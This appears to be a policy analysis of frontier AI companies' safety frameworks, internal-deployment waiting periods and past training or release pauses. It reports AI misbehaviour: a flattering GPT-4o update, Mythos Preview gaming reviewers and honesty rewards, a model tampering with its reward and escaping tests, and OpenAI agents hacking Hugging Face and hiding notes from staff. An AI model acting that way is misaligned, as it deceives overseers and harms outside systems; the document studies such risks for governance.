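The first complaint depends mostly on arithmetic. If "several months" means six, and research runs at five times its 2024 speed throughout, the company makes 6 × 5 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it meets the lagging indicator. The essay rounds this up to about three years. Its assumptions give two and a half, but they leave out the time research takes to speed up. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 speed over the preceding six months, that period would add another year and a half of progress.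 If OpenAI took "several" to mean three months, the total would be 15 months plus the progress made while research was speeding up.

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of one generation, and says that a fivefold speed-up would cut the time for such a step to four weeks. At that rate, six months would be enough for six generations, each possibly built with the help of the one before. If the first had a hidden fault, OpenAI could have five later generations to check before the lagging indicator triggered a stop.

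The essay gives too little weight to the parts of the framework that could work sooner. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for a model that it forecasts will reach Critical, so it need not wait for several months of evidence. The leading indicator could trigger a halt to development before any acceleration shows up. The essay dismisses that indicator because a model better than the best human researchers would already exist by then. That is a fair objection to using it as an early warning, but halting then would still be better than halting six generations later. The forecast requirement is more promising, but OpenAI does not say how it would make these forecasts, and a company that wants to continue development has a reason to forecast slow progress.

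The essay also points out that Anthropic set its threshold at twice the usual pace, while OpenAI chose five times. If the normal pace is ninefold growth a year, as in Anthropic's example, double speed gives 81-fold growth in a year, and five times the speed gives 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. Anthropic's threshold should therefore alert the company to the problem much sooner. OpenAI's rule is stricter once a model reaches it, because OpenAI has promised to halt at Critical and Anthropic has not promised to stop at its threshold.

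The essay is right that OpenAI leaves the important terms undefined. Outsiders can't tell what counts as a generation, how to judge whether two steps are equally large, or how many months "several" means. OpenAI also gives no test for a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The company could therefore sincerely believe it was below the threshold while a sincere critic thought it had crossed it.

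The essay's further claim, that measurement error might hide a fivefold speed-up, is less convincing. It cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that the efficiency of pre-training methods doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval). The geometric mean of that range is about eight months. A fivefold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to 1.6 months, with a range of 0.9 to 2.9 months if the relative uncertainty stayed the same. The two ranges do not overlap, so the change would be visible.

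At twice the speed, the doubling time would be four months, with a range of 2.3 to 7.2 months that overlaps with the original range. A lower threshold would therefore give an earlier warning but make it harder to tell whether a model had reached it, which is a bigger problem for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Both would probably face more uncertainty than this calculation suggests, since a few months of data give only a rough estimate and improvements from reinforcement learning are harder to measure.

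The complaint about self-assessment is the best supported. Outside groups tested the biological and cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, and another group tested whether it hid what it could do. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked ability that no outsider evaluated. The framework calls for outside tests only when OpenAI thinks they are warranted and they are "available and feasible". An outsider would need access to internal records to judge how fast a company's research is going. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data show that a company can grant such access.

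As an alternative, the essay proposes that OpenAI stop when an independent body finds that AI can complete half of all tasks that take a person two months. The essay estimates that this is about two years away if the task length at which AI succeeds half the time keeps doubling every three and a half months. But two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, roughly 22 times the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. At that rate, a 22-fold increase takes four and a half doublings, or about 16 months, which is shorter than the essay's estimate.

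This threshold would be well defined, unlike OpenAI's, and outsiders could check it once suitable tests existed. But 16 hours was already close to the longest that METR could measure without new tasks. Someone would have to create tests more than twenty times as long, and find people to do the same work for comparison, in little more than a year.

### Google DeepMind starts before the threshold

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. In its September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The company systematically looks for risks, analyses what the model can do, and then explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. On 17 April 2026, version 3.1 added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas.

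DeepMind applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and as part of its normal development. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Starting early makes it less important exactly where the threshold is. If a safeguard takes four months to build and a new model generation arrives every four weeks, a company that starts at the threshold will train four more generations before the safeguard is ready, unless it pauses training.

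### When a competitor is less careful

Holding back a dangerous model may achieve little if a competitor soon releases a similar one. Anthropic and OpenAI both account for this, but they start from opposite positions.

OpenAI requires its full safeguards by default, but it may reduce its requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a High or Critical system with that ability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

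The last condition offers limited protection. If the competitor's safeguards stop 10% of attacks, OpenAI could satisfy it by stopping 20%. Protection therefore depends largely on how OpenAI judges the effect on overall risk. Any one company might reasonably conclude that it would add little risk, but if five companies in turn concluded the same, the total increase could be large.

The argument for lowering safeguards is also weaker for self-improvement than for weapons. Someone who can already get weapon instructions from one company's model gains little from a second model that gives the same answer. But a model that quietly sabotages its successors inside OpenAI adds a new danger, however careless OpenAI's competitors are.

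Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first arises when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a company six months ahead could spend at most about six months on the problem.

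In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that its own risks are contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it does. This duty does not apply if even one competitor is careless or has safeguards Anthropic cannot assess. If there were four such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting the evidence it needs on each, it would have the evidence on all four only about 41% of the time.

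Third, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic commits to making a serious effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These duties don't cover the case where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is also when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. If Anthropic then goes ahead partly because others would create similar risks anyway, and it considers the industry's overall risk high, it must explain that reasoning in its risk report. The report must cover how competitors compare, what benefits Anthropic expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

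The difference between the two companies matters most when they don't know what competitors are doing, which is probably the usual situation because companies reveal little about their internal research. OpenAI's rule is more cautious in that situation, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that another developer has released or built something dangerous without comparable ones. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack that information.

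The table compares the two companies' thresholds for AI that does AI research.

| | Anthropic, automated AI research | OpenAI, High self-improvement | OpenAI, Critical self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 2, April 2025 |
| Trigger | AI could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles largely through automation | AI helps as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
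| What the company must do | Publish its risk analysis and carry out its own safety plans | Have security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment | Specify and meet a Critical standard for safeguards and security |
| Step that must wait | None, unless a competitor clause applies | Deployment | Further development |
| Effect of competitors | Must delay if clearly ahead and risks are not contained, or if less protective than competitors that all have strong safeguards | May lower safeguards if another developer lacks comparable ones, subject to conditions | Same as for High |

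## Should a new model pass a gate before the company uses it itself?

A new model can influence its successor months before the public sees either, through the code, experiments and training data that staff produce with it. A gate at general release can protect the public from misuse, but it comes too late to prevent this influence.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that internal use alone could pose unacceptable risks, and that thieves could steal a powerful model even if the company only stored it. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, forecast them before training and pay more attention to security throughout development.

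A strict release gate can make matters worse if nothing restrains internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from mid-2026, warns against withholding a model from the public without also delaying development and internal deployment. By then, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from the public for four months. During such a delay, the company can keep using its best model for research, while outsiders have to judge progress from older ones.

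Companies may also run their internal models with fewer safeguards. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models without some of their usual safeguards in tests where the models broke into other companies' systems.

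### How far ahead are the internal models?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on how much internal models speed up research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

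METR estimates a pace on well-specified tasks of twice the March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models even after older tests have become too easy. Scores are mainly useful for measuring how far apart two models are. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the earlier trend at about 15.5 points a year. Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, roughly 161, a gain that would previously have taken about six months. Anthropic includes its internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

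METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about 29 points a year. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

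METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the estimate implies that without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

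A METR chart shows when most Anthropic employees could first use each internal model. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses this chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was 5.4 or 4.5 points, depending on how one treats a period when Anthropic's public model Claude Fable was unavailable.

Five points is about four months of progress at the old pace, or two months at the current one, and more than half the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The gap may be larger for the people building the next model, since some researchers probably had access before most employees did. But these seven months include Anthropic's unusually long delay in releasing Mythos, and they cover only one company.

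The gap also limits what outsiders can know. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

Outside review of internal models can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. Even if it had found a serious danger, the models could already have helped develop their successors by the time it published.

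Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has since said it meets the part of the threshold on dramatic acceleration. Under Anthropic's framework, crossing that threshold does not by itself stop the company from using a new model for research.

### Proposals for an earlier gate

The simplest proposal is to let nobody use a new model for real work until testers have had a minimum time with it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the company send an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. If anyone changes the weights, the fingerprint changes, so the auditor can later confirm which checkpoint staff are using without holding a copy.

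Staff may then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These include problems with long tasks, memory, and large groups of agents working together. The company can keep training the checkpoint in the meantime, but each new version needs its own hash and wait.

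The rule covers a family of models once any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period, so a company cannot avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could let staff use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a narrower restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of his five principles for a federal law is a speed limit on self-improvement, which would bar a company from using a new frontier model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days at first, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He describes the shorter wait as an experiment and says Anthropic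 may lengthen it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer delay, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group wants to slow development and postpone the point when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also bar companies from using a model to help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days.

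### One checkpoint under each rule

Suppose that on day 0 a company finishes training a checkpoint much more capable than any earlier model and files its hash. The company releases the checkpoint to the public on day 40. The table shows what staff could do with the checkpoint under each rule.

| Rule | Day 5 | Day 30 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang, 10-day wait | Safety testing only | Any use | Any use |
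| annawang, 90-day wait | Safety testing only | Safety testing only | Any use |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No work on improving future models | Any use | Any use |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days | No work on improving future models | No work on improving future models | Any use |
| AI Futures Project, nine months | No AI research | No AI research | No AI research until about day 270 |
| Brinton, release first | No research and development | No research and development | Any use |
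| Patel, 90 days after release | No work on its successor | No work on its successor | No work on its successor until day 130 |

The rules differ most on ordinary work. On day 5, an accountant at the company could use the checkpoint to check a spreadsheet under every rule except annawang's. Her rule is stricter in those first days but easier to enforce, because any use except testing breaks it, so an auditor does not have to ask what the work was for.

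Release dates matter only under the last two rules. If the company delayed release until day 200, it could start using the checkpoint for research that day under Brinton's rule, or on day 290 under Patel's. Under the other rules, the company could keep the model secret forever and still use it for research after the waiting period. Anthropic's current practice allows research use without release. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, but a new model can start helping with its successor after two weeks.

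A waiting period works as a release gate only if the company also sets conditions for ending it and has someone approve the model. Otherwise, the wait ends on a fixed date, even if the testers have found something alarming or haven't tested anything. Anthropic did something similar to a gate when it delayed pre-training its next model until January and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

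Waiting also doesn't make the tests safe. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged, models broke into outside systems during evaluations, and most of these rules would allow evaluations from the first day. A company therefore needs isolated test environments and working monitors before day 0, however long it then waits.

### How much time would a wait buy?

During a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might speed up. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because slower research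 on one model also delays the models after it.

Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, a 60-day wait is far too short. The result depends on one speculative model, but the reason for it is simple. At a growth rate of 29 AECI points a year, a model 14 days older is only about 1 point weaker. With a 60-day wait the difference is about 5 points, roughly the gap Brinton found between internal and public models, and with a nine-month age limit it is about 22.

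If progress doubled in speed again, the same 60 days would hold back about 10 points. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that age limits restrict companies most when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will ever improve that quickly should also object less, because they would expect the rule to burden companies only slightly.

A short wait may still be useful for finding faults, but that depends mainly on how long testers have with each model, and 10 or 14 days looks too short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which considers at least 20 business days (four weeks) appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and actively tested it for three. Testers can save time by starting on earlier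 checkpoints, but however many copies of an agent they run, they cannot watch it work on a month-long project in ten days.

Progress can also build up during a wait. If a company could not train for 90 days but could keep improving its training methods, it might apply those improvements all at once when the wait ended and produce a larger jump than testers were ready for. For this reason, annawang would not stop the company from training the next checkpoint. A wait that restricts only use reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the company could still use the new model to turn months of saved-up ideas into experiments within days.

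Another option is to cap the computing power a company may use to make its models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think such a cap is about as good as an age limit or slightly better, though they say they could easily change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while an age limit has more effect in the long run. Politics aside, they think combining the two would be best.

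An age limit also lets a company improve the tools and instructions around an old model, and some agents have made large gains that way without any change to their weights. The limit could block useful repairs too. If a company retrained its nine-month-old research model to remove a fault, the repaired version might count as new and have to wait another nine months. elifland and romeo mention a version that avoids this problem by letting a company use any model that is no more capable than the ones it trained a set number of months ago, but someone would then have to measure capability, which is harder than checking a date.

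### Telling safety work from capability work

Rules that restrict only AI research require someone to decide what counts as AI research. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to make the company's monitoring software run twice as fast. This helps safety, but the same technique might also speed up the next training run. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and companies know much more about their own research than a regulator does.

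The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, because a company may need its best model to find faults in that model or to watch other agents. If companies abused the exemptions, the group would remove them. It also suggests exempting only safety research that the company publishes with nearly all the code. A company would then gain little by disguising capability work as safety work, since its competitors could read the results. However, researchers might avoid testing their most important methods if they had to reveal them, and the results might then be less informative about the models the company really uses.

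The exemption for testing in annawang's rule is narrower, but it could still be abused. To find out whether a model would sabotage research, testers have to give it realistic research tasks. If it does them honestly, the company may get a better training method and want to keep it. An auditor could require that everything the model produces in tests stay out of the company's codebase and training data. People would still remember good ideas they had seen, so the company would benefit a little from the tests, but that is much less serious than letting agents work on the next model all day.

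A company might also get around a rule on internal research by paying someone else to do the work. For example, an outside customer could use the released model to generate training data and sell it to the company. The AI Futures Project raises this problem with its proposed limits on computing power, and suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. An age limit would need a similar condition.

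### Which checkpoints get tested?

The rules also affect which checkpoints a company shows to testers. If every checkpoint offered for testing delayed the next stage of training, a company that wanted to move quickly would offer as few as possible. Testers might see only the first and last versions, and miss a change in behaviour that began in between.

Filing hashes gives the company the opposite incentive, since the wait starts only when it files one. With a 10-day wait, a company that filed a hash every day would always have a ten-day-old checkpoint ready for use. But ten checkpoints would be waiting at any one time, and testers probably could not examine them all thoroughly. The auditor would have a complete list of versions, but a hash shows only that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, not that anyone tested it.

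One solution would be to test a representative checkpoint thoroughly and give later ones a shorter set of tests. annawang mentions that the wait could start from any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the company finally uses. Someone other than the company should decide what is similar enough. A few days of reinforcement learning might barely change a model's benchmark scores while teaching it to hide failed tests.

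### Competitors at home and abroad

A company that waits alone may lose ground to its competitors. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so waiting 60 days with every new model could use up much of a company's lead. The Straits Times suggests that the difference between the 60 to 90 days he recommends and the 14 days Anthropic adopted reflects the pressure on AI companies to keep up. A law would remove most of this disadvantage within the United States by making other American companies wait too.

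Such a gate would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow them down, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

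How much this helps depends on how much a rival copies. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind and a waiting period delays American companies by four months. The gap shrinks to two months if the Chinese company loses no time, or to four if it depends on copying and loses two months itself. A short wait seems acceptable in either case, but a nine-month age limit might not be if the Chinese company does most of its own research.

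Rules that require release first could also help foreign competitors. If a company must give the public access to a model 90 days before using it for research, a foreign competitor could use the model for its own research before the company does. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. That would stop casual use, but British government testers have found ways past the safeguards of every system they have tested, and a well-funded competitor would have a strong reason to look for them.

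### Releasing a model in order to use it

Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. He reasons that if a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of agents corrupting training data inside the company. He claims that the problems a company must solve before public use are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

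The risks of internal use and public release overlap, but each includes some that the other doesn't. A model might reliably follow its developer's instructions and still give dangerous answers to a user who jailbreaks it. It would be unsafe for the public, but a small team of trusted researchers could probably use it. Another model might refuse every request about weapons and still quietly sabotage its successor. Public use would help most in finding faults that show up across many kinds of ordinary work, because millions of people try things that testers never think of.

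Patel's argument about incentives is stronger. He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow because a release requires misuse filters, legal work, agreements with cloud companies and extra training for tasks that AI research doesn't need. A company that expects to earn far more from reaching superintelligence first may see this work as a distraction. If the company had to release a model before using it for research, it would have a reason to do the work, and governments and the public would see what the model can do before it helps build a stronger one.

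The same incentive could also push a company to release a model too early. Suppose a new model would greatly speed up research, but its protection against biological misuse needs another two months of work. Under Patel's rule, each day of delay in releasing the model would also delay the company's own use of it for research. The executive at the release gate would therefore be under more pressure to decide that the protection was good enough. Patel says companies should take the time to build proper safeguards and need not release every model. But a company that takes his advice can't use its best model for research while a less careful competitor uses a similar one.

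An age limit avoids this pressure because the wait starts when training ends, whether or not the company releases the model. It could still close most of the gap. If a company cannot use a new model for research for nine months, it will usually want to sell it in the meantime, and the AI Futures Project expects that the public would then often have models before internal researchers did. A company could also keep a hazardous model private without lengthening the wait. This seems better than requiring release, although it doesn't guarantee that the public will see a model before that model starts work on its successor.

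If lawmakers still preferred to require release first, they would need to define release carefully. Otherwise, a company could offer a model at a price almost nobody would pay, or limit it to a few questions a day, and start the 90-day count. It could also release a version that refuses AI research, as Patel suggests, and then use an unrestricted version internally. Three months of public use would reveal little about how the unrestricted version behaves when asked to design its successor, so the company would still have to test it on that work before using it for that.

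## Have release gates held when holding was costly?

A company loses very little by having a release gate as long as every model passes. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the leading AI companies faced several decisions where stopping meant losing time, customers or a lead over competitors. The useful facts about each decision are what triggered it, what stopped and for how long, what the company lost by stopping, who decided, and whether a published rule required the stop. The rule matters because outsiders can rely on it next time, whereas they can't tell whether a company would stop again if it stopped only because its executives thought it wise.

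### A flattering update gets through

In the earliest of these cases, the gate let a bad change through. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published its account on 2 May. The automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured flattery. It released the model on the basis of the test and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

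One cause was a new training signal that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The same bias could skew the trial's results, because people who enjoy flattery will also prefer the version that flatters them.

Delaying a routine update for a week or two would probably have done OpenAI little harm, so the gate seems to have failed because of what the company counted as evidence. OpenAI promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even if only testers' impressions pointed to a problem. It had to apply that standard to a much more valuable model in September 2026.

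### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready in time.

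The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception was much wider in the second version. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, which may be why so many people missed it.

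On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the promise with risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change affected future ones. For example, its earlier commitment to protect more capable models against theft by state-backed attackers became a recommendation to the whole industry.

Anthropic also replaced its threshold for AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. The new threshold was much higher, set at compressing two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer committed to making that case.

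Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they would help anyone build a weapon. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The US government had shifted its priorities to competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to implement, since the research organisation RAND describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

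The main argument was that if Anthropic stopped and others did not, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report a further argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason to be less than candid. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so it was tempting to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

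Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Some said its employees had described the policy as binding, and that people had relied on this when deciding where to work. Defenders replied that the policy had always allowed for changes, and that a first attempt at a new kind of rule was bound to change a great deal. The text did allow for changes, but a promise made in advance is meant to settle the decision before the pressure arrives, and it settles very little if the company can cancel it once keeping it becomes hard. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

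Both work at GovAI but were writing for themselves, not the institute. Their first reaction was rather negative, but it became more positive as they studied the details. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the openness of the new risk reports.

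They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness. They would have liked Anthropic to promise minimum spending or staffing for safety, or to require board approval before deploying very capable models. Those promises would have placed little burden on Anthropic and would not have depended on what competitors did.

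Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025 with a reasonable burden. The company therefore kept the commitment at a level it could manage, then withdrew it before reaching the levels it expected to be far more burdensome.

### Mythos is withheld, and Fable is switched off

Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back its best model anyway. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to a closed network of partners. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company's reason was that models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The partners could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software first.

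No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this, because none covers hacking. The February rewrite had removed earlier references to cyber operations. Anthropic did this voluntarily, giving up general sales of its most capable model for about nine weeks, until it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June.

The gate for internal use was much quicker. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that testers could not easily recreate long, networked tasks in so short a time.

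Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, it switched the model off for everyone to comply with a government order, not because it had found a fault, as commentators sometimes imply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government instructed the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply at once only by disabling both models for all customers.

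Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said that the letter gave no details. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, known flaws, and found that other public models could detect them without any special technique. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

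The government later lifted the controls, according to an ITPro headline that appears alongside Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By the end of August, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as a model its customers used.

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people very quickly if it has to. It provides little evidence about Anthropic's own release gate, which the model had already passed after what the company describes as thousands of hours of attempts to break its safeguards.

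### Stopping in the middle of training

Some of the most expensive stops happened before any model was ready for release. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers returned to a checkpoint from before these habits and changed the tasks that had produced them.

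According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring staff were producing training environments (tasks together with the code that scores them) faster than anyone could check them. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and put those back only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

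The freeze had a weakness that other gates have also had. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

Anthropic later tried to measure the value of this checking. It trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat or already had. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. A normal training run has a much smaller share of flawed environments, so the experiment probably exaggerates what the freeze prevented. The result still suggests that a month's delay was justified.

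The first stops to attract wide attention followed an attack in July. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board unknown to OpenAI's staff.

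OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. When it announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

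The second trigger was OpenAI's warning on 7 August that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. In that case its framework did require a slowdown, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. OpenAI presented the two developments together, so it is hard to tell how much of the August pause came from the rule and how much from the attack. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started or would end.

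OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored agents. That expense will recur for as long as the monitoring lasts. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI lost $12.3 billion on its operations in the second quarter, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). At that rate, it lost $15 million in less than three hours.

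The lost time probably hurt OpenAI more. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that some investors were disappointed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a new model would still arrive soon but the pause would affect later ones.

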